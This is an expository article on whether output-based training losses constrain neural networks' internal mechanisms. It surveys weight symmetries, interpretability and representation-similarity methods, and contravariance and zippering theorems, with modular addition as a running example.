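# Whether output-level training constrains the internal mechanisms of neural networks

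## What a training loss measures and what counts as a mechanism

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers inside it. Engineers train the network by feeding it examples, scoring its answers, and changing the numbers to improve the score, which is called a loss when lower is better. Most losses are computed only from the network's outputs, usually as an average over many examples, and training with such a loss is called output-level training. The loss does not measure the steps the network takes to produce its outputs, and researchers disagree about how far training determines those steps. Some hold that it leaves them open, some that a demanding enough task forces them, and some that separately trained networks arrive at the same algorithm but implement it differently. The disagreement matters for out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs of a kind not represented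 in the training data. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, note that such inputs tend to widen the differences between networks that otherwise give similar answers.

### From weights to a loss

In the simplest kind of network, numbers pass through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants, and applies a simple nonlinear operation σ to every entry of the result. With one hidden layer between input and output, the whole function is

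f(x; θ) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where θ stands for all the weights and constants together. The most common choice of σ, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Each entry of a layer belongs to one unit (or neuron), and the values that the units take for a given input are the layer's activations.

*Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (2019) gives the usual form of the loss over T training examples, each an input x with a target answer y:

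L(θ) = (1/T) Σ ℓ(y, f(x; θ))

Here ℓ scores a single answer. Gradient descent starts from random weights, computes how L would change if each weight changed slightly, moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers L, and repeats. A run is one such training from its own random start.

The weights enter this formula only through f. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, define the loss as a composition of two functions, the network and a measure of the gap between its prediction and the target. Two settings of the weights that give the same outputs on the training inputs therefore have the same loss, even if their internal computations differ. Because the loss is an average over examples, a network can also reach a low loss by getting different examples right in different ways. The gradient, however, depends on the weights themselves,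 so training can move two networks with equal loss in different directions and can favour some internal solutions over others with the same loss.

### Function, mechanism and level

A network's function is its mapping from inputs to outputs, and its mechanism is the internal causal process that produces those outputs. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, take the term "mechanism" from the philosophy of science, where it means a set of entities and activities organised to produce some phenomenon. They accept that success at a task does not reveal how the network does it, but they still count behaviour as evidence, because odd errors in edge cases and patterns of breakdown can indicate a particular algorithm. Klabunde and colleagues point out that if two networks give different answers, their activations must differ at some layer, unless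 the final layer accounts for the whole difference. Differences in answers are therefore safer evidence about internals than matching answers, which do not show whether the activations match.

Williams and colleagues also argue that no level of description is uniquely mechanistic. A biologist can treat a neuron's firing as a basic event or explain how ion channels produce it, and both accounts describe mechanisms. Four levels cover most of the literature on neural networks.

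| Level | What researchers compare | Two networks count as the same when |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The individual numbers in θ | The numbers match, after allowance for reordering and rescaling of units |
| Components and connections | Circuits: subsets of parts and links that reproduce most of the performance on one task | The same parts, joined in the same way, carry the task |
| Representations | The pattern of activity that each input produces at a layer | Inputs stand in the same relations to one another |
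| Algorithm | The steps of the computation, whatever parts carry them out | The steps match |

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) built networks that count as the same or different depending on the level at which they are compared. The networks' task is to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms for it. Four sort the list and compare the result with the expected sequence, and two look for duplicates by counting. They hard-coded each algorithm into a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, and then generated 100 variants of each with different architectures and weights but the same algorithm. All 600 networks reached at least 96% accuracy. Comparing their answers gives roughly one kind of network, comparing their algorithms gives six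 (or two, if they are grouped into sorting and counting), and comparing their weights gives 600.

Sun and Toneva's own score runs from 0 to 1 and is high when similarity between representations does not distinguish implementations of one algorithm from those of another. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting family and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the coarse grouping into families also appears in the activations.

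These networks are hand-built, so they show what is possible rather than what training produces. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a similar split in trained language models. Work that followed circuits across model sizes and stages of training found that the high-level mechanisms stayed consistent while the neurons involved fluctuated considerably. They argue that a statement such as "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" is therefore at the wrong level, and that a scientific theory should describe mechanisms at a level that stays invariant.

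The drawback of that advice is that anyone can make two networks match by describing them coarsely enough. In Sun and Toneva's framework, the coarsest description of a network is a single box that turns inputs into answers, and it fits every network with the same function. A finding that two networks share a mechanism is therefore informative only to the extent that the chosen description could have failed to fit one of them.

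### Why raw weights mislead

The weights look like the obvious place to start a comparison, since they fix everything else. The trouble is that many settings of the weights amount to the same network. The output of a network with one hidden layer is a sum over hidden units,

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + …

and the order of the terms in a sum makes no difference. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) states the general result: reorder the hidden units, moving each unit's incoming and outgoing weights along with it, and the layer computes exactly the same function. This is permutation symmetry.

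A ReLU network with two hidden units can compute the absolute value of x. The first unit has incoming weight 1, the second has incoming weight −1, and the output adds the two units. Swapping the order of the units changes the incoming weights from (1, −1) to (−1, 1), which point in opposite directions, but each unit still does the same job. Averaging the two sets of weights gives (0, 0), and a network with those weights outputs zero for every input.

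A layer of n distinct units can be rearranged in n! ways, and these counts multiply across hidden layers, so two hidden layers of ten units already allow about 13 trillion equivalent settings. In ReLU networks, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and constant by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number also leaves the output unchanged. Transformers allow a larger set of such changes. Their attention layers, which determine how much each position in a text draws on the others, multiply two weight matrices together. Zhao and colleagues show that one matrix can be multiplied by any invertible matrix if the other is multiplied by the matching inverse.

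Outputs can therefore identify weights at best up to these transformations. Two independently trained networks will almost certainly have different weights, and that difference alone is not evidence that their mechanisms differ. But separate runs can also produce different mechanisms. For example, no reordering turns a sorting network into a counting network.

### A recurring example: modular addition

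Modular addition is a task small enough to inspect completely. The network receives two whole numbers a and b, each between 0 and p − 1, and must return a + b mod p, the remainder when their sum is divided by p. With p = 113, the inputs 110 and 5 sum to 115, so the answer is 2. Earlier work on small transformers made this task standard. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) uses it to distinguish two ways a network can produce correct answers. The network can store a table that lists the answer for each pair, or it can carry out one procedure that works for every pair.

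There are 113², or 12,769, possible pairs. A table that covered all of them would agree with the rule everywhere, so no test of inputs and outputs could tell the two apart. If the table covered only the training pairs, testing it on the rest would reveal the difference. Freeborn trained a small transformer on a random 60% of the pairs and tested it on the others. Accuracy on the training pairs quickly rose to near perfection, while accuracy on the held-out pairs stayed low for many more training steps before rising sharply to almost the same level. Freeborn reads this as a shift from partial memorisation to a general rule. Training accuracy could not have revealed the shift because it was already near its ceiling.

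A network's mechanism can also fall between a table and a rule. Since a + b equals b + a, a table that ignored the order of its inputs would correctly answer the roughly 60% of Freeborn's held-out pairs that appear in reverse order in the training set, and it would do so without any arithmetic. Near-perfect held-out accuracy does rule out a table of the training pairs, but it leaves open which procedure the network follows, because trained networks can compute the sum by more than one algorithm.

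### Tools that intervene

To find out which parts of a network matter for a task, researchers change something inside it and watch the output. In ablation, they remove a component's contribution, for example by setting its activations to zero or to their average, and measure how much performance falls. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a more specific method, activation patching, as overwriting some activations with ones saved while the network processed a different input.

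Suppose the modular-addition network is working on (110, 5), where the right answer is 2, and a researcher copies into one component the activations it had for (20, 9), where the answer was 29. If the output changes to 25, the component carries the first number, since 20 + 5 = 25. If it changes to 6, the component carries the second, since 110 + 9 leaves remainder 6. If it changes to 29, the component already holds the finished sum, or everything needed to compute it. Ablating the same component would have shown only that it mattered. Researchers can also patch a single connection, so that one downstream component receives the substitute value and all the others receive the original. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes this approach as more surgical.

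Both methods miss whatever the experimenter did not vary. If a second component can take over from the first, ablating the first may do little damage and make it look irrelevant. The value substituted for a component's output also matters, since the component may never output zero in ordinary use. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that changing the performance metric or the way of corrupting the input can lead to different conclusions about the same model, and gives tentative evidence that some corruptions push the model into out-of-distribution behaviour. Researchers who claim to have found a circuit should therefore state which interventions they used. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, includes this in the definition of a circuit, which must reproduce the target behaviour "under specified interventions".

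### Tools that compare representations

Researchers use patching to study one network at a time. To compare two networks, they give both the same inputs and record the activations at a chosen layer of each. This produces two tables, each with a row per input and a column per unit. The columns in one table do not correspond to those in the other, so any similarity measure has to ignore some differences between the tables, and measures differ in which ones they ignore.

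Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of units in the first network and the weighted sum in the second that correlate most strongly across the inputs. It then finds further pairs uncorrelated with the earlier ones and averages the correlations. The result stays the same under any invertible linear transformation of the units, including extreme stretching, so a direction that dominates one network's activity can match a direction that barely varies in the other. CCA also fails when a layer has more dimensions than there are inputs, because some weighted sum of its units will then fit almost any pattern over the inputs, and unrelated layers match perfectly. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) showed in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that every measure with the same invariance has this problem.

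Their alternative was centred kernel alignment (CKA), which *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) describes as a summary of whether two representations agree on how similar pairs of examples are. For each network one computes the dot product between the centred activations of every pair of inputs, which gives a square table K for the first network and K′ for the second. Then

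CKA = tr(KK′) / √(tr(K²) · tr(K′²))

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. This is the cosine of the angle between the two tables. CKA ignores rotation, shifts and uniform rescaling, but it does respond to stretching, and directions with large variance count for most. A faint direction on which the answer depends may hardly register. Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA, unlike CCA, could reliably match up layers of networks trained from different random starts.

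Nearest-neighbour overlap discards more information. For each input, it lists the k other inputs with the closest activations in each network, then counts how many inputs the two lists share. It discards the distances between inputs and the arrangement of inputs that are far apart.

The choice of similarity measure can decide the result. One current dispute is over the Platonic representation hypothesis, which proposes that models converge toward a shared representation as they become more capable. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that wide layers raise global similarity scores, even for unrelated representations, when there are few inputs relative to the width. Correcting for width and depth largely removed the apparent convergence in global measures, but neighbourhood agreement remained. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026)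 objects that this comparison varied both the scale (local or global) and the aspect of the representation being compared. When relational structure was compared at both scales, agreement across vision-language models survived the correction at both. Neither result is evidence about causation, because a similarity score cannot show that later layers use the pattern the two networks share.

### Three questions about sameness

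Whether training determines a network's mechanism involves three questions. Two concern mechanistic consistency, which means using the same mechanism either across separate training runs or across the inputs to one network. The third is whether a mechanism persists when training resumes.

To test whether a mechanism recurs across runs, researchers train the network again from different random initial weights, with the same data and architecture, and compare the results. Biderman and colleagues observe that researchers who study a phenomenon over many random seeds have implicitly treated the details of each seed as noise. These researchers are choosing the level of detail at which to describe a mechanism, often without saying so.

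Comparing mechanisms across inputs involves only a single network. A modular-addition network could look up some pairs in a table and compute the rest. If every run arrived at the same mixture, the mechanism would be consistent across runs but inconsistent across inputs. It is equally conceivable that each network applies one procedure to all pairs, but that the procedure differs between networks. Zhao describes the same problem in language models, where an explanation of how a model copies a name in one family of prompts does not automatically explain how it answers factual questions or writes code.

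Persistence concerns whether a mechanism stays the same over time. Developers often continue training a network after its first training ends, on new data or for a new purpose, and earlier findings about its internals then describe an old set of weights. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn that in models updated after deployment, the mechanism behind a behaviour may change while measured performance stays the same. An extreme example would be a modular-addition network that gradually switched from using the rule to using a complete table of answers, since its outputs would stay the same on all 12,769 pairs.

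## The view that output training leaves the mechanism open

Many settings of a network's weights produce the same outputs. An output-level loss depends on the weights only through the outputs, so it is the same for all of these settings. If some of them use different mechanisms, the loss does not determine which mechanism the network learns.

### How far the premises hold

By definition, an output-level loss depends only on a network's outputs, but developers often add other terms to the training objective. For example, weight decay continually shrinks the weights during training, so it favors the network with smaller weights when two networks have identical outputs. The argument that output training leaves the mechanism open therefore applies only to the output part of such an objective.

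Reordering a network's units gives many weight settings with the same outputs, but the argument needs settings that differ by more than relabelling. Some classes of network have hardly any. *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions with Bounded Input Degree* (2026) covers networks without added constants whose nonlinear operation is a typical polynomial of high degree. Only three changes to such a network preserve its function: reordering units, removing units that contribute nothing, and merging units with identical incoming weights. The proof requires a degree that grows with the square of the widest layer's width. For a width of ten, the degree must be at least 914, far higher than engineers use. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) shows that most architectures of the more familiar ReLU networks have some region of weight settings where the function determines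 the weights, up to symmetry. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove that outputs fix much of the internal structure of minimal solutions to hard tasks, which supports the opposing view.

The two identifiability theorems compare functions on every possible input, but a loss compares outputs only on the training inputs, so the loss constrains the mechanism less than the theorems suggest.

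The two premises do not imply that training is equally likely to end at each of the equal-loss settings. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey of open problems for mathematicians, illustrates this with a Bayesian learner, which spreads probability over all settings of the weights according to how well they fit. A solution surrounded by many others that fit almost as well collects more probability than an isolated one with the same loss. Whether gradient descent favours the same solutions is an open problem.

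### The smallest case

Take a network with one input, one hidden unit, one output and no nonlinear operation:

y = w₂ · w₁ · x

Suppose a linear network with one hidden unit computes w₂w₁x and is trained to output 6x. The squared-error loss is (w₂w₁ − 6)² times the average of x², so it is zero whenever the two weights multiply to 6, as they do for (w₁, w₂) = (2, 3), (1, 6) and (−6, −1). For the input x = 1, the hidden unit's activity is 2, 1 and −6 respectively, but the output is 6 each time. All three networks output 6x for every input, so no amount of input-output data could distinguish them.

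The starting weights, which do not appear in the loss formula, determine which of these solutions training reaches. Each step of gradient descent changes w₁ in proportion to w₂, and w₂ in proportion to w₁, with the same factor for both. If the steps are very small, the difference w₂² − w₁² therefore stays nearly constant. A network that starts at (0, 2.24), where the difference is about 5, ends near (2, 3). One that starts at (0, 5.92) ends near (1, 6), and one that starts with two equal, tiny positive weights ends with both near 2.45.

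Few people would say that these three networks have different mechanisms. The hidden unit carries the same quantity on a different scale, and CKA, which ignores scale, gives every pair of them a perfect score. With two hidden units, networks that compute the same function can also differ in which inputs they represent as similar. Suppose the task is to copy a pair of numbers. One network passes both through unchanged. Another multiplies the first number by 10 and the second by 0.1 on the way in, and undoes this on the way out. In the first network, the hidden activity for the input (1, 1) is equally far from the activities for (1, 0) and (0, 1). In the second, it is 0.1 away from the activity for (1, 0) and 10 away from the activity for (0, 1).

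### All the optimal solutions of a linear network

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works out how far this freedom extends for linear networks with two layers of weights and any number of inputs and outputs. Such a network computes ŷ = W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are matrices. The hidden layer must be at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output. As with the paired matrices in attention layers, an optimal pair stays optimal if W₁ is replaced with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, where Q is any invertible matrix. The stretched network above is the case where Q has 10 and 0.1 on its diagonal.

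This recipe misses some solutions, for instance those that carry useless information into the hidden layer and discard it afterwards. The complete set has the form

W₁ = Q√S Vᵀ + Γ₁Pᵢ + Γ₂Pᵤ

W₂ = U√S Q⁺ + Ψ + Γ₃(I − HH⁺)

The product USVᵀ is the best single matrix for the task, factored into the input directions that matter (V), their strengths (S) and the output directions they drive (U). Q now has one row per hidden unit and one column per direction that the task uses. Its entries are arbitrary as long as its columns are independent, and Q⁺ undoes it. Pᵢ picks out input directions that vary in the data but have no bearing on the target. Γ₁ maps these into the hidden layer almost arbitrarily, and Ψ cancels their effect on the output. Pᵤ picks out directions that never occur in the training data, so Γ₂ is free. H contains the hidden activities on the training inputs. Γ₃ is also free, and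 acts only on hidden directions that those inputs never activate.

On the training inputs X, the hidden activities are H = Q√S VᵀX + Γ₁PᵢX. Both free matrices, Q and Γ₁, appear in this expression, but neither affects the outputs. The hidden layer only has to preserve enough information for W₂ to produce the required outputs. Braun and colleagues illustrated this with a task in which a network learns where each of several items belongs in a hierarchy. They picked an optimal solution whose hidden activities form the shape of an elephant. The similarities between items in that layer are highly structured but unrelated to the hierarchy.

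The same freedom makes some standard methods of interpreting a network unreliable. When Braun and colleagues moved a network at random through its set of optimal solutions, the outputs stayed fixed, but a linear decoder fitted to the original hidden activities soon stopped working. Scoring outputs on more data does not solve the problem, because even the optimal solutions with the lowest possible error on a second, unseen dataset include some with arbitrary hidden activity. Tying the similarities in hidden activity to the task requires a constraint on more than outputs, such as the smallest possible weights or tolerance of noise in the weights.

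Nonlinear networks can be changed in similar ways, although nobody has fully described their solutions. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on images of handwritten digits, then adjusted it until its activations for 1,024 training images collectively resembled a picture of two elephants. They required only that the predicted digit for each training image stay the same, which is a looser condition than equal loss. They also scrambled the similarities between activations while preserving the network's function exactly, for example by adding units with no outgoing weights.

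That last manipulation is a weak example of a different mechanism, because a unit with no outgoing weights doesn't affect the output. Yamins and Nayebi show that redundant units can dominate a similarity comparison and make two functionally equivalent networks look arbitrarily different, even when the part that does the task is the same in both. Every solution of a linear network also uses the same algorithm, which multiplies the input by two matrices in turn. The elephants are therefore strong evidence that outputs do not determine representations, but much weaker evidence that outputs do not determine algorithms.

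### A stored table and a shared rule

Modular addition gives a cleaner example of a difference in algorithm. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) compares a stored table and a shared rule that assign exactly the same probability to every answer. For each input pair (a, b), both produce p scores, one per possible answer, and convert them into probabilities. The table stores a separate list of scores for each pair, while the rule uses a single list for all pairs and looks up each answer's score by how far the answer is from a + b.

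Lžičař counts the independent small changes to the predictions that each implementation permits. Adding the same constant to all p scores in a list does not change the probabilities, so each list permits p − 1 such changes. The table has p² lists and therefore permits p²(p − 1) changes, while the rule has one list and permits p − 1. The counts are 100 and 4 for p = 5, and 1,430,128 and 112 for p = 113, the value in the earlier example.

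With p = 5, someone could edit the table to make the answer 3 slightly more likely for the pair (1, 1), where the right answer is 2, without affecting any other pair. The corresponding edit to the rule raises the score for "one more than the right answer". This makes one wrong answer more likely for each of the 25 pairs, such as 3 for (1, 1) and 1 for (2, 3).

Adding idle parameters or duplicating existing ones does not change these counts, so they do not simply measure the number of weights. They do depend on which changes are allowed. If the rule is part of a larger system in which each pair's scores can change separately, the same predictions at the same point again have 100 permitted changes. Lžičař found the same dependence in an ordinary network with two hidden layers, trained on all 25 pairs. The count was 100 when all the weights could vary and 4 when only changes shared across pairs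 were allowed. Networks with random, untrained weights gave the same two numbers. The count therefore measures a proposed mechanism together with a set of allowed interventions, and it cannot be used to tell whether training produced a table or a rule. It contributes to the argument by giving an exact size for a difference that does not appear in the predictions.

### A recurrent network and a chain with the same behaviour

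Networks that behave identically can differ just as sharply in their wiring. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two small networks of noisy on-off units. One is recurrent, meaning that its activity feeds back. Each of its four units takes input from the other three and indicates whether an odd number of them are on, with 78% to 85% reliability. The other is a feed-forward chain in which each unit copies the one before it with about 70% reliability. The experimenter sets the first unit and reads an output two steps later, from the first unit of the recurrent network or the third unit of the chain.

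Over two steps in the recurrent network, the starting state of every unit except the first reaches the output along two paths, and the two contributions cancel. The first unit's starting state reaches the output along three paths, so one contribution survives. The output is therefore a noisy copy of the input, correct with probability 0.578. The chain also makes a noisy copy, and He and colleagues chose the reliability of its copying steps so that two steps give exactly the same probability. The two networks have the same output probabilities from each of the 16 starting states, so no number of trials at this delay can distinguish them.

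Internal recordings easily distinguish the two networks. Recording one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials, and recording all four takes about four trials. The networks also respond differently after one step and after three. More generally, every recurrent network has a feed-forward twin that matches it at any single chosen delay. The twin needs a fresh copy of all the units for each time step, so it grows with the delay. A loss that scored outputs at several delays would rule out the small chain described here, and a limit on size would rule out many of the larger twins.

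### An imitation that memorises

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a case in which ordinary training produced a mismatch, whereas in the comparisons so far someone built or adjusted the alternative solution on purpose. The case involves transcoders, which researchers train to reproduce a network layer's output from its input with few units active at a time. They substitute the transcoder for the layer because it is easier to interpret, but this is useful only if the transcoder works the way the layer does.

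Olah's original layer computes the absolute value of each number in its input, with two ReLU units per number, as in the two-unit network described earlier. A transcoder trained on random inputs recovered these units almost exactly. Olah then made 5% of the data a single input, with 1 in its first three positions and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder developed a unit that responds to that input and produces the whole output by itself. The units that normally handle those three positions shifted so that they don't activate on it. The original layer doesn't treat this input as special, so anyone reading the transcoder as an explanation of the layer would wrongly conclude that the layer had memorised the input.

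Olah found that the memorising unit appears only when the data contain a repeated input and the training objective penalises activity. Memorisation reduces the penalty because one active unit replaces three. The example is therefore not a pure case of the equal-loss argument, since a term that measures internal activity led training to the wrong mechanism. The transcoder and the layer also compute different functions. When Olah added a penalty for differences in how their outputs respond to small changes in the input, the memorising unit disappeared, though the neighbouring units stayed slightly off. If the two components computed the same function everywhere, they would respond identically to such changes, and this penalty could not have separated them. Olah calls the note very preliminary and asks readers to hold its claims with low confidence. The example still shows how a close match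 on the training data can coexist with a false account of the internal mechanism.

### What training usually finds

Except for the transcoder, these results are existence proofs. They show that a network can have unusual internal mechanisms without a higher loss, but not how often training produces such a network. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis ignores how a network could reach a given solution in practice. A defender of shared mechanisms can accept every theorem above and still argue that gradient descent, from ordinary starting points, never reaches these solutions.

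There is good evidence for that reply. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) looked for unusual solutions to standard neuroscience tasks. Standard training kept producing the same prototypical solutions. To get others, the experimenters had to penalise each new network whenever its activity could be predicted from that of earlier networks. The resulting networks held information in continually changing activity, instead of in the stable resting states that the usual solutions use as memory. Some of them did better than the usual solutions on difficult out-of-distribution tests, so the usual solutions were not simply the best ones available.

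Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, started instead from an already trained network. Their method finds directions in which the weights can change with almost no effect on the outputs, takes a small step, corrects any drift in the outputs, and repeats. It can also steer towards solutions whose activations differ as much as possible from the original network's. They applied it to recurrent networks that must remember three on-off values. Ten separately trained networks had activations close to the starting network's, while the steered networks' activations were far from them. All of these networks solved the task with over 99.9% accuracy.

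Huang and colleagues applied the same method to an image classifier with 22 million parameters. They changed its weights by only 1.3%, and it lost less than 1% of its accuracy on the standard ImageNet test. By CKA, the altered network resembled the original less than an untrained network did, and less than any of seven other trained models that differed in size, architecture and training objective. The match in function is approximate, since the method held the outputs fixed on just 512 images, and some of the altered memory networks behaved differently when the researchers disturbed them or lengthened the wait.

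These experiments support the reply as a prediction about ordinary training runs, because they show that strange solutions exist near the ones training finds, but ordinary training does not reach them. They also count against the idea that trained networks resemble each other because the task forces a single representation, since in that case these nearby solutions would not exist. Huang and colleagues suggest that the resemblance may come from the optimiser, which samples a narrow part of what the task allows. If so, the equal-loss argument is right that the loss allows different mechanisms, but it is a poor guide to trained networks because the optimiser narrows the range further.

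The similarity scores may also understate how much the mechanism varies. When Huang and colleagues let a memory network's weights wander without steering, its activations ended no further from the original's, by the usual measures, than those of a separately trained network. But the network now stored memories differently. The original had stored its eight possible memories as eight resting states. After the weights had wandered, those states were gone, and the activity kept drifting inside eight separate regions, mostly in directions that do not affect the output.

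How far output training leaves the mechanism open depends partly on the task. Huang and colleagues trained image classifiers of several widths on tasks ranging from a few classes to many, and measured the share of weight directions in which a small step leaves the outputs nearly unchanged. As the number of classes rose, this share fell, and the outputs became more sensitive to steps in the directions that the method followed. Even the narrowest network on the hardest version of the task kept a large share of directions that barely affected the outputs.

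## The view that demanding tasks force a mechanism

Huang and colleagues' image classifiers had less internal freedom when they had to distinguish more classes. This pattern fits a general claim that Cao and Yamins (2021) call the contravariance principle in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*: fewer networks can solve a harder task, and those that do are more alike. If the claim holds, a loss that scores only outputs can determine the mechanism when the task is demanding enough.

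### The contravariance principle

Cao and Yamins wanted to explain a finding from neuroscience. Researchers had trained networks to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, without using any neural data, and found that the networks' layers predicted recordings of neurons in the primate visual cortex far better than other models did. This match would be a strange coincidence if many unrelated mechanisms could sort photographs equally well.

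Cao and Yamins define task A as harder than task B if every system that solves A can also solve B. The solutions to A are then a subset of the solutions to B, so A cannot have more solutions than B. They call this principle a tautology. They contrast the 1,000-category task with telling two geometric shapes apart on a plain grey background, which a far wider range of networks can do.

A stricter task has fewer solutions by definition, but the remaining solutions need not be more alike, since they could be two at opposite extremes. Cao and Yamins argue that solutions to a hard task will be more alike because success requires the right functional parts in the right arrangement, so any two successful systems will share them, much as separate lineages of swimming animals evolved fins. They expect the resemblance only in features that matter for the function, and they present the principle as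 a heuristic that can fail. Because spare capacity allows extra solutions, they expect the approach to work best with networks just large enough for the task.

Cao and Yamins recommend that experimenters use hard, natural tasks from the start. Neuroscientists often reduce a task to its simplest version before studying it, but a simple version may have many dissimilar solutions. By the same reasoning, separately trained networks should be most likely to differ on a toy problem such as modular addition.

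### Matching layers and matching units

Yamins and Nayebi replace "hard" and "alike" with quantities they can prove theorems about. They compare two networks, A and B, by each unit's value just before its nonlinear operation.

Two networks, A and B, are weakly aligned at a layer if a single affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) turns A's values into B's for every input, without losing information. Each unit in B can then be a mixture of all the units in A. The networks are strongly aligned if each unit in A corresponds to its own unit in B with the same value, up to rescaling.

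Yamins and Nayebi call each unit's value an axis. In a ReLU network, an axis is used if it is positive for some of the task's inputs and negative for others, the next layer gives the unit nonzero weight, and no other unit has the same switching point. An axis that stays positive acts as a linear term, which the neighbouring matrices could absorb, and one that stays negative contributes nothing.

The number of used axes gives a measure of difficulty. For a given architecture and layer, m is the smallest number of used axes with which any network can bring the loss down to a chosen level. If the layer has d units, and A and B are weakly aligned both there and at the next layer, then under the conditions on usedness

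share of A's axes with an exact partner in B ≥ m/d

If a task requires a layer of 100 units to use 60 axes, at least 60% of the layer's axes must match. In a layer of 600 units, the same task guarantees a match for only 10%.

### Why a kink survives

The proof depends on the bend in a ReLU's graph at zero. Suppose a layer of network A has two units with values u and v, and the corresponding layer of network B has units with values u + v and u − v. The two layers are weakly aligned, since either pair of values can be computed from the other.

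The next layer of A is a weighted sum of ReLU(u) and ReLU(v), so its slope changes along the lines u = 0 and v = 0. The next layer of B changes slope along the diagonals u = −v and u = v. At u = 0, v = 1, A's next layer bends but B's is straight, because u + v is positive and u − v is negative near that point. An affine map cannot create a bend where the function was straight, and it can flatten one only by losing information. So no affine map that preserves information can turn A's next layer into B's, and weak alignment fails after the ReLU.

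If the networks are weakly aligned on both sides of the ReLU, they must bend in the same places. Each bend lies where some unit's value is zero, and two affine functions that are zero on the same line must be multiples of each other. Every used unit in A therefore matches a unit in B up to scale. Linear networks have no bends, which is why the matrix Q in Braun and colleagues' solutions is unconstrained.

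Yamins and Nayebi prove a similar result for softplus, a smooth approximation of ReLU, using curvature in place of bends. They also give a version for layers that match only approximately. It subtracts a penalty that grows with the mismatch, but the penalty contains a constant that they have not calculated for any standard architecture.

### How agreement spreads backwards

The argument so far assumes weak alignment at two neighbouring layers, which still needs an explanation. Earlier experiments had compared image networks trained from different random starts. The networks were close to matching linearly before each nonlinear operation, matched less closely after it, and were closer again after the next matrix was applied. Researchers named this pattern zippering, after the teeth of a zip.

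The zippering theorem applies to two networks that are weakly aligned at the last layer compared and whose earlier layers are all minimal. A layer is minimal, roughly, if each unit produces an effect on the next layer that no other unit in its layer could produce. Under these conditions, the networks are strongly aligned at all the earlier layers, except for a set of weight settings that has zero probability of being drawn at random.

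The proof works backwards from the output. Each network's values at the last layer have the form

b + v₁φ(g₁(x)) + v₂φ(g₂(x)) + …

where φ is the nonlinear operation and gⱼ(x) is the value of unit j one layer down, as a function of the original input x. If the two sums agree, they must bend at the same inputs. Minimality gives each unit a bend of its own, so each has exactly one partner in the other network. Outside the exceptional set, partners compute the same function of the input up to scale. That is strong alignment one layer down, and the argument starts again from there.

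The main threat to this proof is a null network, a stack of layers that transforms its input and then exactly undoes the transformation. If someone inserted such a stack near the start of one network and near the end of an identical copy, the two would compute the same function with different layers in between. Yamins and Nayebi show that minimality rules out most such constructions and that the rest lie in the exceptional set.

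Their approximate version makes the cost of distance visible. With a final mismatch e, the share of axes in a layer of width d that match to accuracy θ (where 1 is perfect) is at least

1 − e² · (L₁² · L₂² · …) / ((1 − θ)² · d)

Each L limits how much an error can grow when traced back through one layer. For a layer of 100 units, with an accuracy of 0.9 and L = 2 throughout, the final mismatch must be below about 0.02 to guarantee that 60% of the axes match five layers back. For the same guarantee ten layers back, it must be below about 0.0006. In a deep network, small differences at the output can therefore make the guarantee useless near the input.

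The zippering theorem starts from two networks whose last layers already match, so it leads from a shared function to shared internals. Task difficulty does not appear in it. The contravariance principle is the stronger claim that a shared task leads to shared internals. Two classifiers with equal accuracy can make mistakes on different images, and the theorem does not show that harder tasks remove such differences. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is "probably inevitable" for minimal solutions to hard tasks, but that conclusion also requires showing that networks that solve the same hard task compute the same function.

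### Whether trained networks meet the conditions

Minimality is the condition most in doubt, since engineers usually build networks with far more weights than the task needs. Yamins and Nayebi reply that the relevant measure is the ratio of required axes to layer width (m/d). A network can have many redundant weight settings and still use most of its units. They suspect that m/d is often moderate or high, because image models have layers of only 768 to 3,072 units for a very broad visual task, and because larger language models keep reaching lower losses, which suggests that the added units are useful.

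This answers the evidence from Huang and colleagues, who counted weight directions that barely affect the outputs, not unused units. The scaling argument is weaker, because a lower loss shows that some of the added units help, but not that every unit has a distinct effect. Yamins and Nayebi treat their estimate as a starting guess and propose measuring m by narrowing layers, removing units, or retraining at restricted widths.

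The proofs also need a continuous range of inputs around each bend. A modular-addition network receives only 12,769 distinct inputs. These produce isolated points in each layer, which leave no neighbourhood in which to observe a change of slope. An image network's inputs come closer to a continuous range, but its loss compares outputs only at the training images.

Gradient descent does not draw weights at random, so it might end up in the exceptional set even though that set has zero probability under random sampling. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why it would, but leave the question to later work.

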